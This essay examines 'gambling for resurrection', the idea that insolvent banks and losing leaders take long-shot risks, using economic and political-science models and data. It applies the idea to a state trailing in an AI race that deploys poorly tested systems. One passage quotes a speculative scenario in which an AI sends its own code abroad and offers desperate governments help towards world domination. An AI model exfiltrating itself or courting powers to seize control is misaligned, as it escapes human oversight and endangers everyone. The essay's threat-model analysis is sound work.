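# Gambling for resurrection: would a state losing an AI race accept the risk of catastrophe?

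## What is gambling for resurrection, and how could it apply to an AI race?

Gambling for resurrection means choosing a risky option that offers a small chance of recovery when you expect a ruinous loss anyway. Economists use the phrase for failing banks, and political scientists use it for leaders who are losing wars. The same reasoning might lead a state that is falling behind in artificial intelligence (AI) to deploy a poorly tested system in the hope of catching up.

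### An insolvent bank

Suppose a bank has assets worth 95 and debts of 100. If it closes today, its creditors share the 95 and its owners get nothing. Now suppose the owners can put all the assets into a venture with a one-in-five chance of leaving the bank with 120 and a four-in-five chance of leaving it with 60. On average the venture leaves 72, a loss of 23. Owners who had to cover any unpaid debts themselves would have no reason to invest in it.

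Limited liability puts the owners in a different position, because they never have to pay in more when the bank falls short.

| | Assets | Owners get | Creditors get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close now | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Venture succeeds (20%) | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| Venture fails (80%) | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Venture, on average | 72 | 4 | 68 |

The owners expect to gain 4 and the creditors expect to lose 27, so the venture has an expected net loss of 23.

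The variance of a choice measures how widely its possible outcomes are spread around their average. Closing the bank has no variance, while the venture's outcomes lie 48 above its average and 12 below it. The owners want that spread because they collect only the amount above 100. Their payoff is max(*A* − 100, 0), where *A* is the value of the assets, so any certain outcome below 100 is worth nothing to them.

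They also have a truncated downside, meaning that a worse outcome brings them no further personal loss. If the 60 in the example were zero, so that failure wiped out the bank completely, the creditors' expected loss would rise from 27 to 75, while the owners' expected gain would still be 4.

Limited liability alone does not produce this result. The owners of a healthy bank with assets of 130 and debts of 100 would refuse the same venture, in which the bank could gain 25 or lose 35. They already have 30, and the venture would leave them with 55 one time in five and otherwise nothing, an average of 11. The odds and the legal protection are the same as before, but these owners have 30 to lose.

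A healthy firm that borrows enough can still shift the risk of ruin to its lenders. In *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined*, Kuszmaul (2026) considers a gambler who makes only fair bets, which neither gain nor lose on average. Without borrowing, the gambler's chance of multiplying a stake by *r* before going broke is at most 1/*r*. If the gambler can bet *L* times what they own, the best strategy succeeds with a probability of about *r*^(−1/*L*). With tenfold leverage, the chance of a thousandfold gain is therefore about one in two, compared with at most one in a thousand without borrowing. The bets are still fair, but the lenders now bear the rare, enormous losses. An onlooker can therefore infer very little from a long run of success about whether the bets were good for anyone else.

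### From banks to wars

The phrase was already in use when *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (Romer and Weingast, 1991) applied it to the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, took deposits and made mostly home loans. By 1981, a surge in interest rates had wiped out the industry's net worth at market values. Many insolvent thrifts, which the economist Edward Kane called "zombies", stayed open. Because the federal government insured their deposits, they could keep attracting money and putting it into high-risk investments. The owners would keep any gains, while the insurer, and ultimately taxpayers, would cover the losses. Romer and Weingast blame Congress for letting this continue, because its members repeatedly held regulators back.

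Delaying the closure of insolvent thrifts was expensive. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a chapter in a history of the period by the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, counts 415 insolvent thrifts still open at the end of 1982. It cites an estimate that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The whole crisis eventually cost about $160 billion.

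Economists disagree about how much of that was gambling. In *Looting*, Akerlof and Romer (1993) argue that the strategy, which some economists had nicknamed "fourth-quarter football", is a poor description of what many thrifts did. Many did not even ask borrowers to fill in a loan application, which a lender hoping the loan would pay off would have checked. Their explanation is that owners were paying themselves more than the thrift was worth and leaving the debts to the government, which gave the owners a certain profit and required no gamble.

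Later data cast broader doubt on whether distressed banks gamble. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, followed thousands of American banks through 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. In both periods the distressed banks, drawn from the weakest tenth on standard measures of capital and distance from default, mostly became more cautious. Over the following year their assets grew about 8% less than those of other banks, and they cut dividends and rebuilt their capital. Many of these banks were weak but not insolvent, so the result does not rule out gambling by insolvent ones. It does show that having little left to lose does not by itself make the average bank reckless, since managers have reputations to protect and depositors can withdraw their money.

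Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to war. The head of state knows much more about a war than the public does, so the public usually cannot tell whether the war was a sensible choice. It therefore judges leaders by results and removes those who fail. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to continue a war that a well-informed public would end, since peace would mean losing office. The leader is then in the same position as the bank's owners, with office in place of their stake, and the country is in the position of the creditors.

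Goemans (2000), in *War and Punishment*, identified mixed regimes as the governments that would behave this way. In these regimes, several groups compete for power while much of the population has no access to it. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, then defined the gamble simply as deliberately choosing more variance in outcomes while the average stays the same. A commander can increase variance by moving troops from one part of the front to mass them at another, or by introducing a new weapon. The bank's venture also lowered the average, but a gamble doesn't have to. A leader whose possible losses are capped has a reason to take even a fair bet.

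### The AI version

In an AI race, the trailing state is behind the leading state and knows or believes it. It gambles by deploying a less-vetted system, meaning one put into use before the tests and safeguards its makers would otherwise have required. The state catches up if the gamble succeeds, but failure could lead to an AI catastrophe, a very large harm from a system that escapes control or fails, reaching well beyond the state that deployed it.

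For this to count as gambling for resurrection, five things have to be true together:

1. The state is behind, and whoever decides knows it.
2. Losing would be very costly to that person.
3. A less-vetted system offers a real chance of recovery.
4. The decider knows the system is dangerous.
5. No safer option is as good, from where the decider sits.

If any of them fails there may still be a disaster, but it will have a different cause and probably a different remedy.

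A bank can check its balance sheet, but a state would find it harder to tell whether it is behind in an AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Measures of what an AI system can do are also imprecise. A leader could therefore gamble because they wrongly believe their state is behind, or fail to act because they wrongly believe it is ahead.

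Losing an AI race could harm a nation and its leader to different degrees. Some people believe that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at most mental work, could dominate the world. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes differing views on how much would change. In that collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with huge AI-driven advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed nation could survive coming second, but its leader, who decides whether to accept the risk of catastrophe, might still lose office over the defeat.

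Whether haste offers a real chance of recovery depends partly on how far behind a state is and how much time it can save. If a state is twelve months behind and full testing takes two months, skipping the tests still leaves it ten months behind, with a more dangerous system. In the bank's case, this would be a venture whose best outcome was 99. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that models races over risky technology, reaches a similar result. When the rivalry is only moderate, or the trailing side is not very capable, that side leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. It becomes "willing to cut corners to gamble for advantage" when the rivalry is fierce and the gap is small.

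The distressed banks had safer options, such as issuing shares or making fewer loans. States may have safer options too. RAND, the American research organisation, describes plausible scenarios in which nations that lose the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later because they are better at withstanding and recovering from the disruption AI causes. That possibility is a good reason for a nation to be patient, but a weaker one for a leader who expects to be out of office by then.

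The comparison with banks is weakest where it assumes that the gambler's losses are limited. If a bank's gamble fails, its owners lose no more than their stake in the bank. A leader who releases a system that nobody can control may not survive, which would be worse for the leader than losing the race.

### What the gamble could look like

The simplest form of this gamble is early deployment, in which a government uses an AI system, or presses a company to release one, before anyone has finished checking that it behaves as intended.

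A losing state could also hand military functions to AI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, citing the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent for automating the decision to launch. A weaker state might reason that a machine could retaliate before the enemy could stop it, but that speed also leaves less time to catch a false alarm.

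A government could also let AI systems carry out AI research with few human checks. This form of the gamble comes closest to satisfying the arithmetic above. If each generation of systems helps build a better one, progress can accelerate, and a state that removes the human reviewers might close a gap that skipping two months of tests would barely reduce. But any faults the reviewers would have caught also pass into later systems.

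A stranger possibility is that the offer could also come from the AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who in 2016 imagined an AI system sending its own code abroad and offering help towards world domination, preferably to governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain". This scenario is speculative, but such governments would be the most likely to accept.

### Mistakes, cut corners and preventive war

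A leader who wrongly believes a dangerous system is safe is making a mistake rather than gambling. Rendall and colleagues expect such mistakes, because policymakers have no experience of AI far beyond human ability and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Better evidence of the danger can correct a mistake, but it won't deter a leader who already believes the evidence and still chooses to take the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that competition can make a risk worth taking even for people who have not underestimated it. Mistakes and gambles are hard to tell apart from outside, because a leader who is knowingly gambling has good reason to sound confident.

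Rivals in a close race may cut corners even when neither is losing. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce rivalry pushes companies and countries to skimp on safety and security, and that this is already visible among companies. Two rivals running level might each drop a month of testing because a month could decide the race. Each still has a great deal to lose but accepts a little more danger for a better chance of winning. One way to distinguish this from gambling for resurrection is to ask what the same decision-maker would do if its position were secure. Someone gambling for resurrection would go back to testing, just as the healthy bank turned down the venture. In practice the two will be hard to tell apart, because the trailing side in *Safety Not Guaranteed* gambles only when it is fairly close.

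Preventive war is the other response people expect from a state that fears decline. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces it to the difficulty of making binding promises. A rising power cannot guarantee that it will not exploit its strength later, so the declining one may prefer to fight now. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, applies this to AI and warns that fear of a rival's breakthrough could be enough to prompt an attack. The attacker would be trying to stop the rival's programme, which doesn't require an untested system of its own. A leader whose interests matched the nation's exactly could still decide to strike first. Preventive war and gambling on AI are therefore separate choices, and a state could make either without the other. A desperate leader might also start a war as a long shot, in which case the attack would itself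 be a gamble for resurrection.

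## Why would a leader facing defeat prefer a long shot?

A leader who expects to lose office over a defeat has little more to lose by risking a worse one. In Downs and Rocke's model, leaders gamble because the public knows less than they do, whereas in Goemans and Fey's they gamble even though nobody hides anything. If public ignorance is the cause, better information about AI systems might prevent such a gamble in an AI race.

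### A public that can judge only results

Suppose a country is losing a war. Stopping now would mean a loss of 10 for the country. Fighting on offers a one-in-five chance of a victory worth 20 and a four-in-five chance of a defeat with a loss of 40, for an average loss of 28. Anyone who knew these figures and cared only about the country would stop. The leader knows them, but the public sees only whether the war ends well or badly.

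Downs and Rocke treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the public) has to rely on another (the leader) who knows more and may want something different. The public worries that a leader may be too keen to fight, or too timid to act when the country should. Removing leaders whose wars fail deters adventurers, but sometimes the public also removes a good leader who made the best possible decision and was unlucky.

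In the example, a leader who stops is certain to lose office, while one who fights on has a one-in-five chance of keeping it. The leader therefore fights on, which leaves the country worse off by an expected 18.

If the public promised to spare any leader who admits defeat early, the threat of removal would deter reckless wars less, because a leader could start one knowing that they could call it off and stay in office. The public can avoid this problem only by learning enough to judge the decision itself.

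Some leaders have more reason to gamble than others. Prorok (2013) argues that leaders in civil wars are more likely to be punished for doing badly if their supporters and opponents hold them responsible for the war. Leaders held responsible therefore have more reason to prolong a losing war. By the same logic, a leader who took office after their state had fallen behind in AI could blame a predecessor, and would have less reason to gamble than one who had promised to win.

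### A public that knows everything

Goemans and Fey take away the public's ignorance and still find that leaders gamble. Let *x* be the outcome of a conflict for one country, from 0 for total defeat to 1 for total victory. Its leader needs the support of more than half of the selectorate, the *n* people whose backing keeps a leader in office. Each of them supports the leader with probability *s*(*x*), which rises as the outcome improves. The leader cares only about staying in office, which is worth 1, and losing office is worth 0 however it happens. The leader's chance of staying is then roughly

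*u*(*x*) = Φ[√*n*(*s*(*x*) − 1/2)]

Here Φ uses the bell curve to turn the number in brackets into a probability. If each person is as likely to support the leader as not, the number is 0 and the chance is one half. The larger *n* is, the faster the chance changes on either side of that point, because luck averages out in a large group.

The formula traces a stretched S, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. With *n* = 200 and *s*(*x*) = *x*, it gives these values:

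| Outcome *x* | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping office | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

A leader heading for an outcome of 0.45 has a 0.24 chance of survival. Suppose this leader can choose a strategy that leads to 0.30 or 0.60 with equal probability. The average outcome for the country is still 0.45, but the leader's chance of survival rises to 0.46, because the better outcome would add 0.68 to that chance while the worse one would remove only the original 0.24.

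For a leader heading for 0.55, an even gamble between 0.40 and 0.70 instead lowers the chance of survival from 0.76 to 0.54, so this leader refuses. Neither leader likes risk for its own sake, and both value office equally. They choose differently because they start at different points on the curve, which is why Goemans and Fey call their attitudes to risk "institutionally-induced".

The losing leader can do better than an even gamble. Goemans and Fey let leaders choose any gamble with the same average outcome. They find the best one by stretching a string taut over the S-curve and mixing the two outcomes where the straight part of the string meets the curve. For the leader at 0.45, the best gamble is about a 73% chance of an outcome of 0.61 and a 27% chance of total defeat, which raises the chance of survival to 0.69.

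The best gamble includes a risk of total defeat because a leader is almost certain to lose office even at an outcome of 0.30. An outcome of 0 is therefore hardly worse for the leader, and risking it improves the odds of success. The insolvent bank's owners were similarly shielded from further losses. The result about leaders assumes that every way of losing office is equally bad, but Goemans and Fey acknowledge that total defeat might bring a leader a much worse fate.

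By the same calculation, a leader who is narrowly ahead may also gamble. The leader at 0.55 refuses the even gamble, but would accept one with a 90% chance of 0.61 and a 10% chance of total defeat, because it raises the chance of survival from 0.76 to 0.85. With 200 supporters, a leader prefers certainty to every gamble only when the expected outcome is above about 0.61. The range of narrow leads at which a leader would still accept some gambles shrinks as *n* grows, and Goemans and Fey prove their main result for large *n*.

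Their formula is also a rough approximation that overstates the random variation in the number of supporters, by a factor of about two near the halfway mark. With the exact probabilities, the leader at 0.45 has only a 0.09 chance of survival, and the even gamble raises it to 0.50. The approximation therefore makes gambling look less attractive than it is.

The size of the selectorate also matters. Under the formula, the even gamble raises the chance of survival only from 0.41 to 0.43 with 20 supporters, but from 0.01 to 0.50 with 2,000. Goemans and Fey suggest that leaders who answer to more people may have more extreme attitudes to risk, though they leave the question open. Taken literally, this would make a losing elected president keener to gamble than a dictator who depends on a few generals. But the formula assumes that supporters decide independently. Real voters follow the same news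 and influence one another, so a million of them may behave more like a few hundred independent ones.

Even with full information, the public can't prevent the gamble in this model. Supporters would be better off if they could make a binding promise not to punish a leader who began at a disadvantage, but after a bad result they would have no reason to keep it. The leader knows this and so gambles. *Rulers and Generals*, a related model of military command, suggests that generals who expect severe punishment if dismissed may even ignore what they know about the state of the war.

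A public report on the dangers of a less-vetted AI system might not stop a trailing leader from deploying it. The report would help if it led supporters to punish the leader for deploying the system, regardless of the outcome. In Goemans and Fey's model, supporters can't do this because they react only to the final outcome. That simplification is reasonable if a government can deploy a system in secret, but poor if deployment needs a public vote.

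### When the stronger side buys off the gamble

The stronger side can anticipate the gamble and might make concessions to prevent it. In Goemans and Fey's bargaining game, the leader of side 1 either offers a settlement or gambles. The leader of side 2 can accept an offer, or reject it and gamble. If side 1 gambles, side 2 can make the gamble riskier but not safer.

The outcome *x* is now side 1's share of whatever they are fighting over, and side 2 gets 1 − *x*. Side 1's supporters back their leader with probability *x*, and side 2's with probability α(1 − *x*). α measures how easily side 2's supporters are satisfied, compared with side 1's. The larger α is, the less the outcome matters to them, because a smaller share wins their support. Side 2's leader has an even chance of survival with a share of 1/(2α), which is two-thirds when α is 0.75 and two-fifths when α is 1.25.

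Theorem 1 gives the result for a large selectorate, where *x*₀ is the average outcome if the conflict continues:

- If side 2's leader can expect majority support at *x*₀, side 1's leader chooses their own best gamble, which may be no gamble at all if they are secure too.
- If side 2's leader can't expect majority support and α is below 1, side 1 lets side 2 gamble.
- If side 2's leader can't expect majority support and α is above 1, side 1 makes an offer that side 2 accepts.

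The dividing line is α = 1 because that is where the shares the two leaders need to stay in office add up to roughly the total. Side 1's leader needs about half. When α is above 1, side 2's leader needs less than half, so some settlement can keep both in office. When α is below 1, the two leaders together need more than the total, so side 1's leader could save the rival only by giving up their own job.

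A numerical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each side has 200 supporters and side 1 is clearly winning, with *x*₀ = 0.8.

| | α = 0.75 | α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest share side 2's leader will accept | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Side 2's leader survives, with that share or the gamble | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Side 1's leader survives after offering that share | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Side 1's leader survives after letting side 2 gamble | 0.76 | 0.82 |

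In both cases, side 2's leader demands far more than the 0.20 share that side 2 could expect from the conflict itself. When α is 1.25, side 1's leader can accept this demand. When α is 0.75, accepting it would almost certainly end their career, so they let the rival gamble. Goemans and Fey think this is why Britain would not offer terms that might have kept Germany from its submarine gamble in 1917.

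The first case in the theorem depends partly on the rules of the game. Only side 1 can make offers, so when side 1 is losing, the other side can't offer it concessions to prevent the gamble. Goemans and Fey expect their main findings to hold if both sides can make offers, but they don't prove it.

The theorem suggests that a leading state might knowingly refuse the concessions that would stop a rival from gambling on AI. But in the model, side 1 wins totally if side 2's gamble fails, whereas a failed gamble on AI could harm both states. That risk gives the leading state a reason to make concessions, one that side 1 never has.

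### Are risk-seeking leaders rare?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) doubts that many wars happen because leaders like risk. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so leaders who dislike risk or are indifferent to it would prefer any split that gives both more than $30. A leader who loved risk might still prefer to fight. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler, who would keep accepting bets until the state and its regime were gone, and names only Hitler as a possible example.

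Goemans and Fey reply that Fearon describes someone who seeks risk at every level of success. The leader in their model seeks risk only when the expected outcome is bad, and stops once secure in office. This seems a good answer to the objection that risk-seeking leaders are rare, since it requires only an ordinary politician in an unusually bad position.

During a losing streak, a leader who gambles only because they are losing is still hard to tell apart from a compulsive gambler. After a failed gamble, a leader who is still in office is in a worse position and has reason to try something even riskier. Goemans and Fey would expect a series of ever larger gambles, and they think Germany's conduct from 1915 to 1918 fits. A rival would learn that the leader was not a compulsive gambler only if a gamble paid off and the leader stopped.

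Fearon's argument also concerns states that act like a single person, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. In a footnote, he sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while the population bears its burdens, but he calls such cases very important in practice.

Powell points out that even two risk-loving states have no reason to fight, because they could draw lots with the same odds as the war and save its cost. In Fearon's example, they could toss a coin for the $100 and save $40 between them. The risk that the loser won't pay stops them. In principle, the leader of a trailing state could also get a long shot without using an unsafe AI system, by drawing lots with the leading state for control of the technology. But the leading state is unlikely to agree, and nobody could make it hand over the technology if it lost. A love of risk therefore explains why a leader might want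 to gamble, but some failure of bargaining must explain why the gamble is so dangerous.

### Could a country pay its leader to accept defeat?

Bargaining can also take place inside a country. Suppose a war would earn arms manufacturers 10 and cost everyone else 30, and the government cares only about the manufacturers. The government could leave both groups better off than war would by keeping the peace, taking 11 from everyone else and giving it to the manufacturers.

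Davis builds a model around this objection in *War as a Redistributive Problem*. A government weighs the interests of two groups, one that gains from war and one that gains from peace, and can move money between them, though some is lost on the way (a "leaky bucket"). If no money is lost and nothing else prevents a peaceful bargain, war never happens, even if the government cares a hundred times more about the group that wants it. In the example above, war is better for this government only if more than two-thirds of each payment is lost, because then even taking the full 30 would deliver less than 10.

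War becomes more likely when it is costly for the government to take money from those who gain from peace. It becomes less likely when it is costly to take money from those who gain from war, because the government then finds it harder to share out the profits of war.

Davis's argument seriously challenges any theory in which wanting different things from the nation is enough to make a leader gamble. In the earlier example, stopping the war would save the country 18. The country could use part of that to give the leader a pension or a guarantee of safety, and the leader might then stop willingly.

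But Davis accepts that gambles of the kind Goemans and Fey describe can happen even when no value would be lost in compensating the leader. The payment would come after the defeat, when the public would no longer have a reason to make it, so a leader who expected the public to break its word would be right to ignore the offer. A gamble therefore requires both a leader whose interests differ from the country's and something that prevents the country from compensating that leader, such as losses in the transfer or an unreliable promise.

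Which trailing states are likely to gamble on AI depends partly on whether their leaders would trust a promise of safety after losing power. A leader who can trust the courts and has seen predecessors retire in comfort may accept such a promise, but one who imprisoned their own predecessor has reason to doubt it. Some leaders may also value power so much that no pension could make up for losing it.

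### Prospect theory

Prospect theory offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on political institutions. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and take more risk to avoid losses than to secure gains. They also become less sensitive as losses mount, so going from a loss of 100 to a loss of 110 hurts less than going from no loss to a loss of 10. Someone who has already lost a lot therefore has little reason to fear losing a bit more, and strongly wants to get back to where they started.

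*Risk, Reward, and Ruin*, an essay published by SIWPS, a war and peace studies institute, uses this idea to explain why Vladimir Putin has tolerated such heavy casualties in Russia's war in Ukraine. It cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's observation that people at the racetrack bet heavily on the last race, hoping to recover their losses. In *Gambling on War*, Ransom applies prospect theory to the leaders of the First World War, while Goemans and Fey explain the same war through the threat to leaders' positions.

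Both theories can explain why a losing leader takes risks, but they define losing differently. For Goemans and Fey, it means nearing the point where supporters desert, while under prospect theory it means falling below whatever the leader regards as normal or deserved. Two cases could help to distinguish the theories. A leader who is sure to stay in office despite a national defeat should gamble under prospect theory but not under Goemans and Fey's. A leader who is about to lose office even though the country is gaining ground should gamble under Goemans and Fey's theory, but not under prospect theory unless the leader's reference point is their own job.

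That last condition is a weakness. Goemans and Fey point out that researchers have struggled to specify the reference point in advance, which makes prospect theory hard to test. If researchers can choose it afterwards, the theory can fit almost any decision. But Goemans and Fey admit that their own model is also hard to test statistically, because doing so requires detailed knowledge of what leaders expected and wanted. They support it with a single case study.

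Most wars won't show which explanation is right, since a leader who is losing usually feels the loss and fears for their office at the same time. The SIWPS essay uses both explanations, describing Putin as insensitive to further losses but also as needing a victory to justify them to the Russian public.

An AI race might distinguish between the theories more clearly. If prospect theory is right, a state that used to lead in AI should be more tempted to gamble than one that has always trailed by the same distance, because only the first has lost a lead. For Goemans and Fey, that history would matter only if it changed what the leader's supporters demanded. They would also expect a believable promise of a safe and comfortable retirement to make the leader of a trailing state more cautious. Under prospect theory, that promise might do little for a leader who couldn't bear to see the country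 in second place.

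## What happens to leaders whose states lose?

Whether a leader can expect a safe retirement depends largely on how they leave office. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) traced 2,130 leaders who governed 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. Some left in a regular way, under their country's rules or customs, by retiring, reaching a term limit or losing an election. Others left in an irregular way, forced out against those rules, usually through a coup, revolt, assassination or foreign invasion. Goemans recorded the worst thing that happened to each leader within a year of leaving.

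| How the leader lost office | Leaders | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1,298 | 92% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Irregular | 473 | 20% | 41% | 22% | 18% |

About 8% of the leaders who left office in a regular way suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who were forced out. Goemans counts assassinations as irregular removals, so some of the deaths may have been the removal itself rather than a later punishment. This makes little difference to the comparison, because 297 of the 390 leaders who survived an irregular removal (76%) went into exile or prison.

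Based on these figures, a leader would have good reason to fear a coup far more than an election. Goemans and Fey's model leaves out this difference.

### How defeat endangers a leader

Many of the leaders in the table never lost a war, so the table cannot show whether defeat leads to irregular removal. To find out, Goemans used a competing-risks model, which treats each leader as facing two risks at once, regular exit and irregular removal. For each risk, the model estimates a hazard, the chance that a leader still in office will leave that way at a given moment. If a leader loses an election, the model no longer counts them as at risk of a coup from that day. It also adjusts for wealth, economic growth, the leader's age and regime type, and allows for some countries being more dangerous to govern than others.

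Defeat in war multiplied a leader's hazard of irregular removal by about eight in the year it happened, with a margin of error from roughly four to sixteen, but had no clear effect on regular exits. An earlier analysis, Chiozza and Goemans (2004), counted all exits together. When Goemans does the same with the newer data, defeat roughly doubles the overall hazard, but the combined figure doesn't show that the danger comes from irregular removal.

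Goemans gives several reasons why defeat makes a coup more likely. Officers who performed badly expect a reorganisation of the army to end their careers, and they can prevent it by seizing power. Goemans calls this a possible gamble for resurrection by the officers. A defeat is also visible to everyone at once, so each plotter can be more confident that others will join. Bolivia's army overthrew two presidents, Daniel Salamanca and José Luis Tejada Sorzano, over the Chaco War with Paraguay. Sometimes the victors remove the leader, and foreign forces deposed 43 of the leaders in the data.

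A leader's fate can also be better or worse than the country's. Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush both won wars and then lost elections. Idi Amin, Uganda's ruler, sent troops into Tanzania in 1978 while facing a revolt in his own army. Milton Obote, a former Ugandan president, called the invasion a desperate attempt to escape the results of Amin's own plots. Uganda lost the war, but Amin went on to live in a villa in Saudi Arabia.

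The danger depends heavily on the regime. The next table uses Goemans's estimates to show the chance that leaders who came to power irregularly would be removed irregularly within five years. A crisis here is an international confrontation that stops short of war, and a transitional regime is one moving between systems of government.

| Regime | Stays at peace | Starts and loses a crisis | Starts and loses a war |
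|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary democracy | 8% | 9% | 19% |
| Presidential democracy | 14% | 16% | 30% |
| Autocracy | 21% | 24% | 43% |
| Mixed regime | 33% | 37% | 62% |
| Transitional regime | 36% | 41% | 66% |

A leader already in danger of removal can sometimes lower that risk by starting a crisis. The mixed-regime leader in the table has a 33% chance of irregular removal after staying at peace. Starting and winning a crisis lowers it to 19%, while losing one raises it only to 37%, so starting a crisis lowers the risk on average if the chance of winning is above about 23%. War requires much better odds. Victory would lower the risk to about 17% but defeat would raise it to 62%, so the leader would need about a 63% chance of winning to break even. These thresholds are rough, because Goemans's estimates of the benefits of victory are imprecise. They also assume that the conflict caused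 the change in risk, but leaders who start desperate wars may already have been unusually close to a coup.

Goemans thinks the results refute Downs and Rocke's assumption that punishment is already at its limit, so defeat leaves a leader no worse off. The objection is fair for a leader deciding whether to start a war. But a leader who is already losing has to compare a small defeat with a large one, and the punishment for either might still be much the same.

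### Why mixed regimes might gamble more than dictatorships

Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, concludes that leaders of mixed regimes have more reason to gamble than dictators do. The article distinguishes three fates after a war: keeping power, losing it, and losing it along with exile, prison or death. It finds that only leaders of mixed regimes are likely to suffer the last fate whether they lose moderately or disastrously, so they have little to gain from settling for a moderate loss.

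To use invented numbers, suppose leaders count keeping office as a loss of 0, a safe retirement as a loss of 4, and exile, prison or death as a loss of 10. Each leader can settle for a moderate defeat or fight on. Fighting on has a one-in-five chance of saving the leader's position and a four-in-five chance of a disaster, which any leader would count as a loss of 10.

| Leader | Fate after a moderate defeat | Loss from settling | Expected loss from fighting on |
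|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Keeps office | 0 | 8 |
| Elected leader | Retires safely | 4 | 8 |
| Leader of a mixed regime | Exile, prison or death | 10 | 8 |

Dictators and elected leaders settle when they are losing a war, while leaders of mixed regimes fight on. A disastrous defeat would be as bad for a dictator as for the leader of a mixed regime, but the dictator can avoid it by accepting a smaller defeat. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans adds that autocracies withdraw from losing wars so that internal enemies cannot overthrow them, while democracies withdraw to appease the public.

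The main evidence for gambling is that wars last longer and kill more soldiers on both sides when the losing side is a mixed regime. Gambling would produce that pattern, but so would rival factions in the government failing to agree on peace terms, which is also plausible in a regime defined by competing groups.

The figures in *Which Way Out?* fit the theory fairly well, since leaders of mixed regimes were in much more danger after losing a war than autocrats were. But they don't test the theory directly, because the data only separate defeats from draws and victories, and the theory depends on the difference between a moderate defeat and a disastrous one. Autocrats were also hardly safe, with a 43% risk of irregular removal after a defeat, although that figure covers all defeats and the risk after a moderate one may be lower.

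The case of the elected leader seems weaker. In the example, the leader settles only because disaster brings a punishment worse than retirement. If voters would simply retire the leader after a disaster, fighting on would bring an expected punishment of 3.2, compared with 4 for settling, and the leader would gamble. The safety that democracy gives former leaders could therefore make sitting leaders more reckless once they are sure to lose the next election. Something else would have to hold them back, such as punishment by the enemy, concern for the country, or advisers and legislators who refuse to go along.

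Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, built a bargaining model that accounts for what happens to leaders. In the model, leaders concede more when the result of a dispute has less effect on their hold on office, and when losing office would harm them less. This implies that elected leaders should be more willing than others to make peace, because they usually fare well after leaving office and a war's outcome has relatively little effect on how long they stay in it. But the model addresses the choice between bargaining and going to war, and an elected leader who is already losing may be offered fewer terms.

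### Does the public blame the leader who lost?

Estimates like these average over leaders who chose a war and leaders who inherited one, and the public may treat them very differently. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, calls a leader culpable if they were in charge when the war began, or took over during it and were politically connected to a culpable predecessor. In data on 396 leaders in 85 wars, culpable leaders were more likely than others to achieve a favourable outcome. Croco also found that domestic audiences were willing to punish culpable leaders who lost but spared those who were not culpable.

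Croco and Weeks (2016), in *War Outcomes and Leader Tenure*, considered both leaders' culpability and how easily a country's institutions allow its leader to be removed. War outcomes affected how long culpable leaders stayed in office in democracies, and in non-democracies where they were vulnerable to removal. Outcomes did not affect how long non-democratic leaders who were hard to remove stayed in office, whether or not they were culpable.

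This agrees with Goemans that secure dictators can survive defeat. The two studies differ on democracies, where Goemans found no clear link between defeat and regular exits. This may be partly because Goemans estimated a single average effect of defeat. If voters punish leaders who started a losing war and forgive those who inherited it, the average could be close to zero even though the effect on leaders who started the war is large.

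Prorok studied a global random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010 and found that culpable leaders were less likely to end the war or make concessions. Their wars were also more likely to end in an extreme outcome. These extreme outcomes are better evidence of gambling than the length of a war alone, because stubbornness would prolong a war but not necessarily make its result more extreme.

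A leader may be able to shift the blame to someone else. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that interstate wars ending in defeat were shorter when leaders replaced their foreign ministers. They argue that a new minister lets a leader concede without taking full responsibility. They tested only the first half of that argument, because they measured how soon the war ended but not whether the leader then kept office. It is also possible that leaders had already decided to make peace and appointed new ministers to negotiate it. Still, dismissing a minister is far less risky than a gamble, and a leader who expects it to work has less reason to gamble.

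### When exile is no longer safe

Exile used to offer hated leaders a way out. Jean-Claude Duvalier left Haiti for the French Riviera, and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii. Krcmaric argues in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* that international prosecution has taken this option away from leaders responsible for mass atrocities. In 1998, states agreed to create the International Criminal Court and British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile. Before then, leaders responsible for atrocities went into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders. Since then, they have been about six times less likely than other leaders to do so.

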